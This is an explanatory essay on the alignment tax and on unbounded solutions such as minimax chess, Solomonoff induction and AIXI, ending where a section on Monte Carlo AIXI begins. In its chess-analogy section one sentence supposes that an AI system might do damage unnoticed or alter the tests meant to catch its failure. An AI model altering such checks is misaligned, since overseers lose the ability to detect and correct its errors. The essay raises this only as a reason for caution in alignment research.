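# The alignment tax, and why alignment solutions that assume unlimited computing cannot simply be run

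## What the alignment tax is, and what it means to assume unlimited computing

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does what people intend, compared with building a similar system without that assurance. It can include money, researcher time, extra computing, a later release date, or worse performance. The size of the tax matters because it affects whether developers will accept it. A company will probably accept a small tax, but if the tax is ruinous, it may release the unaligned system instead or build nothing.

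Some researchers have proposed solutions to problems of intelligence and alignment that are exact on paper but need more computing than the universe could supply. Running such a solution as written would therefore impose an alignment tax that nobody could meet.

### Aligned, compared with what?

Paul Christiano's widely used definition, from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The key word is "trying". If an assistant buys H apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because its aim was right and only its belief was wrong. An aligned system can also misread an instruction or overlook a side effect. Teaching it more about the world would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

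Without this separation of motive from ability, it would be hard to speak of a tax. If "aligned" meant "does the right thing", every loss of ability would also be a loss of alignment, and nobody could ask how much ability a developer gives up to get alignment. Christiano concedes that the definition is extremely imprecise. It is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to a machine, and he thinks "what H wants" is even more troublesome. This makes the tax imprecise too, since it is defined in terms of alignment.

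The alignment tax is the difference between an aligned system and an unaligned baseline, which is an otherwise comparable system built without the alignment work. If the baseline answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly and the aligned version answers 76, the tax is four questions, or the extra computing needed to bring the aligned version back up to 80. Comparing the aligned version with an obsolete model that scores 70 would make the tax appear negative, but only because the obsolete model isn't a comparable system.

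In the best case, there is no tax. The aligned system needs no more resources than the baseline and is just as capable, so a developer has no reason to release the unaligned one. In the worst case, alignment is impossible in practice, and the developer must choose between an unaligned system and no system. *What is an alignment tax?*, an undated explainer, gives three examples of this case: an aligned system that would take forever to develop, one that would be completely useless, and one that would "require infinite compute". According to the explainer, real cases probably fall somewhere in between.

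Papers on language models often use the term more narrowly. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses it for the capability a model can lose when developers train it to behave as people prefer. The losses it lists include lower scores on reasoning tests than the base model (the model before that training), confidence that matches accuracy less well, and less varied output. These comparisons measure the effects of a training procedure on capability, but they don't show whether the trained model is now trying to do what its operator wants.

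### Solutions that nobody can run

An unbounded solution is a fully specified procedure that solves a problem if given unlimited computing. A bounded solution solves the problem well enough on computers that can exist. For example, suppose a panel has n on/off switches, and exactly one combination opens a door. "Try every combination" is an unbounded solution because a programmer could write it in a few lines and it works for any n. "Put the switches in the correct position" is neither kind of solution, because it leaves out how to find that position.

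*MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, turned this into a test. If you cannot say how you would write a program given a computer the size of Jupiter, you are probably not ready to design a practical version. The essay also distinguishes open problems in AI that have a known brute-force solution, meaning a search through every possibility, and lack only a practical method, from those for which nobody knows even a brute-force solution.

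Having an unbounded solution in hand, one may still be unable to run it, and the reason makes a difference to what would help.

The mildest problem is slowness, which affects both the switch panel and perfect play at chess. Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *On the Computability of AIXI* that perfect chess becomes trivial with infinite computing, because the program can expand every possible line of play. Such a program would eventually finish with the right answer, but it would take far too long.

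Other solutions are incomputable, which means that no program can calculate the answer however long it runs. The classic example is the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given computer program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case, so a faster machine doesn't help. However, a program can make a guess that eventually becomes correct. It runs the program in question, guesses "it never finishes" for as long as that program runs, and switches to "it finishes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, but while the program is running, nobody can tell whether the guess will change, since a program that has run for a century may still stop tomorrow.

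A quantity that running guesses approach in this way is limit computable. Leike and Hutter describe the guessing procedure as an "anytime algorithm". One can stop it at any moment and take away a preliminary answer, which will be close to the truth if the procedure has run long enough, and how long is enough nobody knows. Limit computability is also as far as an ordinary computer can go. Beyond it lie quantities that no program's guesses ever settle on. Leike and Hutter posit that any ideal of a perfect agent has to be at least limit computable, or it would be useless as a guide to practical research. (AIXI, Hutter's own ideal agent, fails this requirement in its standard form.)

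Other solutions assume things that are false of real machines. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything around her, so her surroundings can alter or break her. The standard way to reason under uncertainty is to start with a large collection of possible worlds and rule out those that conflict with what one sees. Alexei can do this, but Emmy cannot because even one complete candidate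 world would not fit in her head.

A bigger computer would not fix this, because Emmy's computer is part of the world she has to model, and enlarging it gives her a larger computer to model. The mathematics of ideal agents mostly describes Alexei. For example, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the original AIXI assumes nothing in the environment ever overwrites the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. This may not hold for a program stored on a physical disk. Another problem arises when the world contains a second copy of such an ideal agent. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), that world falls outside the class of worlds the first copy considers, so theorems that assume the true world is in that class no longer apply.

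An alignment solution that is too slow to run needs a faster method, while an incomputable one needs a target that guesses can approach, even if they never reach it. A solution designed for an agent separate from its environment, like Alexei in "Embedded Agency", needs a different theory, because more hardware would not make it work for an agent that is part of its environment.

### How quickly 2^n gets out of hand

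Each switch added to the panel doubles the number of settings, so n switches have 2^n settings. This is exponential growth, in which adding a fixed amount to the problem multiplies the work. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, contrasts it with polynomial growth, such as n or n², and compares the gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Computer scientists generally call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, and inefficient if it grows exponentially.

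The fastest machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in November 2026 was LineShine, in Shenzhen, which performs 2.198 × 10^18 calculations a second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The table generously assumes that LineShine can try one setting per calculation.

| Switches (n) | Settings (2^n) | Time for LineShine to try them all |
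|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | less than a trillionth of a second |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 18,000 years |
| 1,000 | about 1.1 × 10^301 | about 10^275 years |

The middle row is possible with existing chips, though it would be an absurd use of them. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in January 2026, put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 low-precision calculations a second, so all of them together could work through 100 switches in a little under three years.

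The bottom row would take more computing than the whole universe could have done so far. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001), the physicist Seth Lloyd started from a quantum limit on how many operations a given amount of energy can perform per second, and applied it to all the matter within the horizon of the visible universe. He found that the universe can have performed no more than about 10^120 operations since it began. That is enough for about 400 switches. For 1,000 switches, one would need about 10^181 universes, each computing for its whole history. Waiting would not help either. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculate that in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, the computing still to come is also finite, and comparable to Lloyd's figure.

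More hardware helps surprisingly little, because each doubling of computing capacity allows exactly one more switch in the same running time. Luke Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Even at that rapid pace, going from 100 switches to 1,000 would take 900 doublings, or 525 years, and Lloyd's limit would stop the growth long before then. The pace may already be slowing. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

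An exponential-time algorithm is not always impractical. Aaronson points out that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10000, although only the second is polynomial. Such cases are rare enough that the rule of thumb has held up well.

### Savings that keep the answer and savings that change it

Suppose you want to know whether a name is on a list of a million. You could read the whole list. If the list is in alphabetical order, you can instead look at the middle, see which half the name would be in, and repeat with that half. Twenty looks are enough. This is an exact saving, meaning that you get the same answer, with the same guarantee, for less computing.

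Alternatively, you could read a thousand names picked at random and, if yours is not among them, conclude that it is not on the list. This is a lossy approximation, which saves computing by accepting a possibly worse answer or a weaker guarantee. It works terribly here, because if your name appears once, the sample will miss it 999 times in 1,000. The same sample would work very well for estimating what share of the names begin with M, usually to within three percentage points. Lossy approximations are good enough for some questions, but they do worst when the answer depends on a single rare item.

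Saving computation without losing accuracy depends on knowing something about the problem. Twenty looks are enough because of alphabetical order. Multiplication has a less obvious structure. The method taught in school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, while more advanced methods, as Aaronson notes, take about n log n log log n. For thousand-digit numbers, that is a million steps compared with some 33,000, ignoring constant factors, and the product is exactly the same. The savings can be far larger with the switch panel. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, one can set them one at a time, so 1,000 switches take at most 1,000 tries instead of 2^1000. If nothing clicks, one must be prepared to try practically every setting to be sure of opening the door.

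We often cannot tell in advance which sort of panel we have. Aaronson recounts a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann about deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer could check all 2^n candidates, but for n = 1,000 the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before it finished. Gödel saw no obvious way to rule out a much faster method. The general form of this question is now called the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most experts expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it.

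The difference between the two kinds of saving is especially sharp for alignment, because much of the appeal of an ideal solution is its guarantee. A scaled-down version may need much less computing but lose that guarantee. If running the ideal directly imposes an alignment tax too large for anyone to meet, and a smaller version may not keep the guarantee, what is the ideal useful for?

MIRI says nobody should expect to run a solution that assumes unlimited computing. Solving a problem in principle is meant to find the concepts that any practical solution will need, as probability theory helps engineers who never build a perfect reasoner. Leike and Hutter set a stricter requirement, that a real machine can at least approach the ideal. In MIRI's view, an ideal that failed this requirement might still be useful if somebody learned something transferable from writing it down. But the precedents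 MIRI offers, including chess and probability theory, are all cases where the theory did prove useful, so we can't use them to judge how often an exact solution on paper leads to one that runs.

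## Chess, 1836 to 1997: an exact solution nobody could run

Chess is the precedent MIRI describes in most detail when it defends work on solutions that nobody can run. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* that no machine could play the game. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described a program that would play perfectly on an impossibly large computer. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By MIRI's test of the Jupiter-sized computer, Poe was probably not ready to design a practical chess program.

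### A proof that machines cannot play

Poe wrote about the Turk, a mechanical figure seated at a cabinet, which its owner Johann Maelzel exhibited as a chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also thought he could prove it without examining the cabinet.

He began with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, which he accepted as genuine. Each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so he could imagine wheels and gears doing it. He thought chess was different: "No one move in chess necessarily follows any one other." Spectators disagree about what to play, and even if the machine's own moves were fixed, its opponent's free choices would disrupt them. He called the conclusion "susceptible of a mathematical demonstration, a priori".

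The argument fails because a chess machine can work even though the rules of chess don't determine the next move. It needs a rule of its own that picks one move in every position it might face. Each move the opponent makes is then new input, like the next sum entered into a calculator. In a crude example from Shannon, the machine lists the legal moves in some standard order and plays the first. It would play terribly, but gears could carry out this procedure, and no move by the opponent could make it fail.

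Poe was nearly right about the machine he had in mind. As History of Information's *Edgar Allan Poe Explains the Operation of von Kempelen's Turk* points out, Babbage's Difference Engine could only compute tables. It could not use the result of one operation to decide what to do next, an ability later called conditional branching, which Babbage designed into his next machine. Unlike Poe, Babbage expected that game-playing machines would come. He lost two games to the Turk and was sure it was a hoax, the Library of America (2018) recounts, yet he still held this view in 1864. By 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had built a machine that played king and rook against a lone king and forced checkmate however its human opponent moved.

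Poe had another argument, which is wrong in a more interesting way. On a later page of the essay, in the Southern Literary Messenger, he reasons that a true machine would win every game, because making a machine that always wins is no harder in principle than making one that wins once. The Turk sometimes lost, so it was no machine. Shannon calls this a non sequitur. Still, if computing is free, a perfect player really is no harder to describe than a mediocre one, and may well be easier. Poe left out the cost. (Even a perfect player would not win every game if correct play on both sides leads to a draw, as Shannon suspected it does.)

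### Perfect play, written down

Chess has no dice and no hidden cards, and its rules force every game to end eventually. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that, in any position, there are therefore three possibilities: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. They did not give a practical way to find out which is true.

Shannon's procedure is to list every legal move, every reply, every reply to that, and so on to the end of every possible game. The result is a tree, with the present position at the root and finished games at the tips. The rules supply a score for each tip: +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw, −1 if Black has won. The program then works backward. Where White is to move, a position takes the highest score among the positions White can reach, and where Black is to move, it takes the lowest. This is the minimax rule.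 For one move by each side, the value of a position P is

V(P) = max over i of [ min over j of f(P_ij) ]

where P_ij is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j, and f is its score. Looking further ahead adds another max and another min for each pair of moves.

Shannon illustrates the rule with a small tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The scores here can be any numbers, and higher scores are better for White. The table uses Shannon's three minima and invented values for the other scores.

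| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +5 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +6 | −7 |
| C | +4, −6, 0 | −6 |

White plays A rather than B. Two of Black's three replies to B would leave White ahead, but Black will choose the other one.

Shannon estimated that the tree for a whole game of chess contains about 10^120 lines of play. He assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move by each side gives roughly 10^3 possibilities, and a game has 40 such pairs of moves. A machine that examined one line per microsecond would need about 10^106 years to choose its first move. Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is correct but far below the actual figure. By coincidence, 10^120 is also Lloyd's upper limit on the number of operations the universe can have performed so far.

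There are far fewer positions than lines of play, because different sequences of moves often reach the same position. Shannon put the number of positions at roughly 10^43. Solving each position only once reduces the work by 77 orders of magnitude and keeps the solution exact. At one position per calculation, the supercomputer LineShine would still need more than 10^17 years.

Some games have enough structure to make the search unnecessary. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Westinghouse exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly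 this way. Shannon thought nobody would ever find such a formula for chess, whose rules are too arbitrary and complicated.

### Giving up the guarantee

Since a chess program cannot reach the ends of the tree, it has to stop early and guess who is winning. Shannon proposed a formula for the guess:

f(P) = the sum, over everything in the table, of weight × (White's count − Black's count)

| What the program counts | Weight |
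|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

Doubled, backward and isolated pawns have a negative weight because they are weaknesses. The king's weight is larger than everything else combined, so checkmate outweighs any other gain. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra bishop and an extra pawn, and White has ten more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 1 + 1 = +2.

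This formula is a lossy approximation. Shannon calls the last two weights rough estimates and expects that one could probably find a counterexample to any principle of chess. But the formula also captures differences that an exact evaluation misses. An exact evaluation has only three values, so it treats a huge advantage and a tiny but sufficient one as the same. That is enough for two perfect players, who Shannon imagines would look at the pieces for a moment and either resign or agree to a draw. Against an opponent who makes mistakes, however, being a queen ahead is much better than being a pawn ahead, and the approximate score reflects that.

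Where the program stops also matters. If it stops just after White captures Black's queen, it will rate the position as an easy win for White, even if Black is about to take White's queen in return. Shannon therefore had little faith in what he called type A programs, which examine every line to the same depth. Searching three moves by each side would take about 10^9 evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at a million a second, and the program would still play badly. He preferred type B programs, which follow captures and checks until the position settles and ignore moves that look pointless. Human masters choose in roughly this way. In one experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

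### A saving that costs nothing

By the end of the 1950s, programmers had found a way, called alpha-beta pruning, to skip most of the tree without changing the answer. The small tree above is enough to show how it works.

The program considers White's moves in order. It has to score all three replies to A, and the lowest is +1, so White is already sure of +1. The first reply to B scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or less whatever the other two replies are worth, so the program can drop B without scoring them. The first reply to C scores +4, which is above +1, so the program has to score the second. That reply scores −6, so the program can drop C as well. It has scored six positions instead of nine, and it still chooses A with a value of +1.

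The saving depends on the order in which the program scores positions. If C's −6 had come first, five positions would have been enough. If the program had gone through B, then C, then A, it would have had to score all nine.

In a tree with b moves at every position and a depth of n, counting moves by either side, plain minimax scores b^n end positions. If the program always happens to look at the best move first, alpha-beta scores only

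b^⌈n/2⌉ + b^⌊n/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding n/2 up and down. The Chessprogramming wiki credits the result to Michael Levin in 1961. The exponent falls by half because refuting a bad move takes only one good reply, so at every other level the program can usually look at one move instead of all of them. With 35 moves per position and a depth of 8, plain minimax scores 35^8 = 2,251,875,390,625 end positions, and alpha-beta at its best scores 3,001,249. A machine that scores 200 million positions a second would need about three hours for the former and 15 milliseconds for the latter.

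Real programs don't achieve the best case, since a program that could always identify the best move would have no reason to search. They order moves by rules of thumb, such as trying captures first, and a bad ordering slows the search without making the result less correct. Alpha-beta gives exactly the same answer as minimax, so errors in the evaluation formula that scores positions at the bottom of the tree affect both.

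Pruning does not make perfect chess possible either. Halving the exponent of 10^120 leaves 10^60, which would still take LineShine about 10^34 years. It did let programs with an imperfect evaluation look much further ahead, and this changed which kind of program was better. Shannon had favored type B programs, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, they were the more popular kind until the 1970s, when faster machines and better search algorithms made type A programs stronger.

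### What Deep Blue added

Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes and 480 custom chess chips, examined an average of 200 million positions a second. Its chip designer, Hsu, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that he started out wanting to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, one of the strongest of its day, ran a thousand times faster.

By the time of the final design, chip speed had become "secondary", according to slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. The designers wanted the chip to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus terms for known weaknesses of computers, with room to attach more if new weaknesses appeared. Speed had not been enough in 1996, when Kasparov beat an earlier version that already examined about 100 million positions a second.

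So the machine that won had twice the speed and a better evaluation. It had no guarantee of winning, or even of drawing.

### Ideas or faster machines?

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the possible points. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

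That probably gives hardware too much credit. Programs improved over the same years as machines did, so a regression of strength on computing power will attribute some of the gains from better software to computing. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, raises a similar objection to an older estimate, which attributed all the improvement from 1978 to 1989 to the extra search depth that faster hardware allowed. If that estimate were right, software would have made roughly no progress in eleven years.

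A better test is to change the software and hold the hardware fixed. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke restricted Stockfish 8, a much later program, to fewer and fewer positions until it played at Kasparov's level. Hippke estimated that it could have reached that level on a 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994, which would mean that later ideas reduced the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021 and attributed 50 to 70% of the improvement to algorithms. The games in that comparison were very fast, though, and developers tuned the newer programs on computers that nobody had in 1994, so some of the ideas may have come from having faster machines. Christiano asked about this in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered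 prizes for experiments that would settle it.

Much of what these experiments measure came after Deep Blue. For the 47 years from 1950 to 1997, pruning alone gives a rough estimate. In three minutes, about the average time for a tournament move, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, enough to search to a depth of 6 without pruning or 12 with ideal pruning. To reach 12 without pruning, IBM would have needed a machine more than 90 million times faster. Thompson and colleagues find that the computing used by chess programs grew 38% a year, and at that rate IBM would have waited about 57 years for such a machine.

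The growth in computing mattered about as much. At 38% a year, it multiplied computing power by roughly 400,000 over forty years. Grace cites an estimate that each extra level of search depth takes six times the speed, which is close to the square root of 35, as expected with good pruning. On that basis, faster machines added about seven levels between 1957 and 1997. Without pruning, they would have added fewer than four. Because pruning and faster machines made each other more effective, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the gap was closed by ideas.

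AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress from Alan Turing's 1951 program onward, which does not suggest a single decisive insight after 1950.

### Programs that taught themselves

Shannon considered a program that would adjust its own evaluation formula based on the games it won and lost, but the methods he could think of did not seem practical. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind did something much like this with AlphaZero, which started from the rules of chess and learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts AlphaZero's rating at just under 3500, hundreds of points above any human player.

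This is some evidence against the claim that understanding has to come first. Deep Blue's designers had collected chess knowledge from books, but AlphaZero did not use it. Nobody needed to know what makes a position good to build AlphaZero, and people cannot read the answer from its neural network.

AlphaZero still relies on Shannon's concepts. It searches a tree of moves and replies, although it uses more of its computation to evaluate positions and less to search deeply than most programs do. Its training also depends on an exact statement of which moves are legal and who has won. Its designers could leave out knowledge of how to play chess well, but they still had to know what the problem was and what a solution would have to do.

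Hippke notes that neural networks take orders of magnitude more computing to create than to run. On an old processor, Leela Chess Zero, a program of the same type as AlphaZero, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to play at the same level.

### How far the analogy goes

Shannon chose chess partly because its rules define both the allowed moves and the goal. The rules therefore determine the result at the end of every branch of his game tree. An alignment researcher with unlimited computing could search every possible future and still not know how to score them, because "what H wants", in Christiano's definition, has no exact meaning yet.

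This is a reasonable point in MIRI's favour. If nobody can state the exact solution to alignment, the field is closer to Poe's position than to Shannon's, and it is sensible to look for a precise statement. But practical work could still succeed before anyone finds one. Torres y Quevedo's endgame machine worked 36 years before Shannon's paper, though only on a very small part of the game.

The analogy is a weaker reason to expect a practical solution to follow an exact one. Chess programmers could test every idea by playing games, and a lost game did no harm. When Kasparov won in 1996, IBM's team improved the machine and asked for a rematch. A chess program is also outside the game it plays, like Alexei with his video game, so no move on the board can rewrite the program. An AI system acting in the world might do damage before anyone noticed that the approximation had failed, or might alter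 the tests meant to catch the failure.

A program also didn't need to play perfectly to beat Kasparov, only better than he did. A program that blunders in one game out of a thousand is still a superb chess player. Whether an alignment method with the same failure rate would be acceptable depends on what happens when it fails.

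## Solomonoff induction and AIXI, 1964 to 2026: attempts to make an ideal agent computable

A chess program is given the rules, but an agent in the wider world has to work them out from what it sees. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that even unlimited computing would not make driving a car trivial, because nobody has said exactly what problem a driving machine has to solve. He proposes AIXI, an ideal agent he first described in 2000, as a way to state the problem. AIXI learns how its world works using a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, and it plans with a search much like Shannon's for chess.

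### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. The weight of the data is

M(x) = the sum, over every program p whose output begins with x, of 2^(−ℓ(p))

where x is the data so far, written as a string of bits, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The programs are written for one fixed universal computer, meaning a computer that can run any program. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. M(x) is also the chance that the computer's output would begin with x if its program came from coin flips.

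Suppose that only three programs exist and that the data so far are 010101.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 bits | 1/32 | 01, repeated forever |
| B | 8 bits | 1/256 | 010101, then 1s forever |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0s forever |

Program C is the shortest, but the second bit of the data rules it out. Programs A and B give M(010101) = 1/32 + 1/256 = 9/256. A outputs 0 as the next bit and B outputs 1, so the probability of a 0 is 1/32 divided by 9/256, or about 89%. If the next bit is 1, that rules out A, and all later predictions depend on B alone.

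In theory, the method works very well if some program can compute the probabilities behind the data, because the method's predictions then converge to the true probabilities. Leike and Hutter cite a bound on its errors. If a predictor that already knew the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus some multiple of √E. For example, if that predictor would make 10,000 errors, Solomonoff induction would add at most that multiple of 100. The bound does not account for computing time.

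### From prediction to action

AIXI extends this to an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. At each step k it takes an action a_k, then receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k, which is a number. It chooses the action by this rule:

a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ over o_k, r_k of … max over a_m of Σ over o_m, r_m of [ (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q)) ]

Here m is the last step the agent plans for, and "argmax" means the action with the highest value. Each q is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The final sum includes only programs whose output matches both everything the agent has seen so far and the imagined future being considered.

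The rule is easiest to read from right to left. It gives each possible future a weight and multiplies it by the total reward in that future. It then works backward to the present, taking the maximum over the agent's actions and summing over the world's possible responses. AIXI averages over these responses instead of taking the minimum, as a chess search does, because the world isn't an opponent trying to lower the score.

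For a small example, suppose an agent has a left button and a right button, and two programs fit everything it has seen.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.25 | 1 |

With one press remaining, the left button is worth (1/8 + 1/32) × 0.25, or about 0.039, and the right button is worth 1/32, or about 0.031, so AIXI presses left. With two presses remaining, pressing left twice is worth about 0.078. Pressing right first is worth about 0.094, because the agent can press right again if that yields a reward and switch to left if it doesn't. AIXI therefore presses right first. It needs no separate rule for exploration, because the sum already includes the value of information.

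The results proved for AIXI are weaker than those proved for Solomonoff induction. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Shane Legg, gives the main result, which is that no agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. Other agents may do better in a particular environment. The result is close to true by definition, since AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that average. Hutter (2009) conceded in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking."

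The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer. This choice hardly matters for prediction, because a translator of fixed length turns programs for one computer into programs for another, and new data soon outweigh the difference in starting weights. AIXI, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "dogmatic prior", a choice of universal computer that can make AIXI stick to any given computable policy, as long as that policy's expected rewards stay above some fixed positive level. The prior puts most of the weight on worlds where any departure from the policy ends all future reward, so AIXI never departs and never gets the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) concludes that this "undermines all existing optimality results for AIXI".

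AIXI is exactly defined only once somebody has chosen a universal computer, and the theory has no rule for choosing one. Perfect chess doesn't have this weakness, because minimax gives the right answer on any computer.

### Why AIXI cannot be computed

A program can approach M(x) from below. It alternates among all possible programs and adds a program's weight to a running total whenever that program's output begins with x. The total never decreases, but nobody can tell how far it is below M(x). Solomonoff's predictions, which are ratios of such totals, are limit computable.

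Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable by describing a world designed to defeat it. This world gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does something else. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, a program could also run this world, so it would be one of the possibilities AIXI considers. AIXI would get no reward there and learn to expect none. But doing something else would have an expected value of at least the weight AIXI gives to this world, which is more than zero. AIXI would therefore have to do something other than what AIXI does, which is a contradiction.

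AIXI as usually defined isn't even limit computable, for two reasons. One is that two actions can have equal values. A program can compare actions by refining its estimates of their values until the estimates separate. If the values are equal, this never happens, and the program can't distinguish the tie from a tiny difference. The remedy is to accept any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

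The second reason is that the standard definition for an agent with an unlimited future counts only rewards in futures that last forever. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output at some point, and no general method can identify them all. The definition can also make an agent choose a smaller reward over a larger one. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a single reward of 0.01 in a world that never ends, the agent chooses the 0.01. Leike and Hutter instead count all rewards received, whether or not the world goes on.

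With both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable for any choice of universal computer. If the agent has a fixed, finite lifetime, the margin alone is enough. The margin can shrink toward zero over time, so the agent gives up very little reward. This meets Leike and Hutter's requirement for a useful ideal, but it doesn't bring AIXI much closer to a working machine. Hutter had already written in 2003 that such guesses converge too slowly to be directly useful in practice.

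### AIXItl: searching for programs that can justify themselves

Hutter's own bounded version, AIXItl, considers only agent programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to choose each action. There are about 2^l such programs. AIXItl runs them all and follows the best, which takes about t × 2^l steps per action.

Choosing the best program is hard because the true value of following a program is incomputable. Hutter has each program output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn from then on. A program could then be chosen because it overestimates its reward, so AIXItl accepts only programs for which it has found a mathematical proof that their estimates never exceed their true value.

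It finds the proofs by brute force:

1. List every string of bits of some fixed length, and keep those that are valid proofs that a particular program never overrates itself.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. At every step, run all the remaining programs. If a program takes longer than t, stop it and set its claim to zero.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

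Hutter proves that AIXItl's provable reward is at least as high as that of any program within the limits on length, time and length of proof. This is weaker than a guarantee about actual reward. Suppose program A will earn 7, of which 5 is provable, while program B will earn 9, of which only 2 is provable. AIXItl follows A. A program that performs very well has no influence on AIXItl's actions if none of its reward is provable. A bad choice of universal computer can be even worse, since *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs one that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

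The factor 2^l makes AIXItl impractical. Suppose the supercomputer LineShine ran AIXItl, taking one action a second and allowing each program a billion calculations. It could consider programs of up to 31 bits, or about four characters of text. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Because each extra bit doubles the computing needed, fourfold growth would add two bits a year to the longest program AIXItl could consider. Reaching one kilobyte, still a very short program, would take almost 4,000 years at that rate, but the computing required would reach Lloyd's limit for the whole universe after about 170 years, at 368 bits, or 46 characters.

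The proof search takes even more computation, although AIXItl has to do it only once. A proof about a program has to describe that program, so it is normally much longer than the program. Checking every string of 1,000 bits, at about 1,000² steps each, takes some 10^307 steps. That is about 10^187 times as many steps as the universe can have computed so far.

Before settling on this design, Hutter tried a simpler one that limited the environment programs to length l and time t and then planned by brute force. In chess, such an agent would outplay any brute-force minimax program, but it would need 2^l times as much computation. He called this useless because brute-force minimax programs play badly.

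AIXItl thus keeps much of AIXI's generality, but it reduces the computing required only from an infinite amount to a finite one. Hutter thought that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality would "almost certainly be a very difficult task".

### Monte Carlo AIXI: a version that runs

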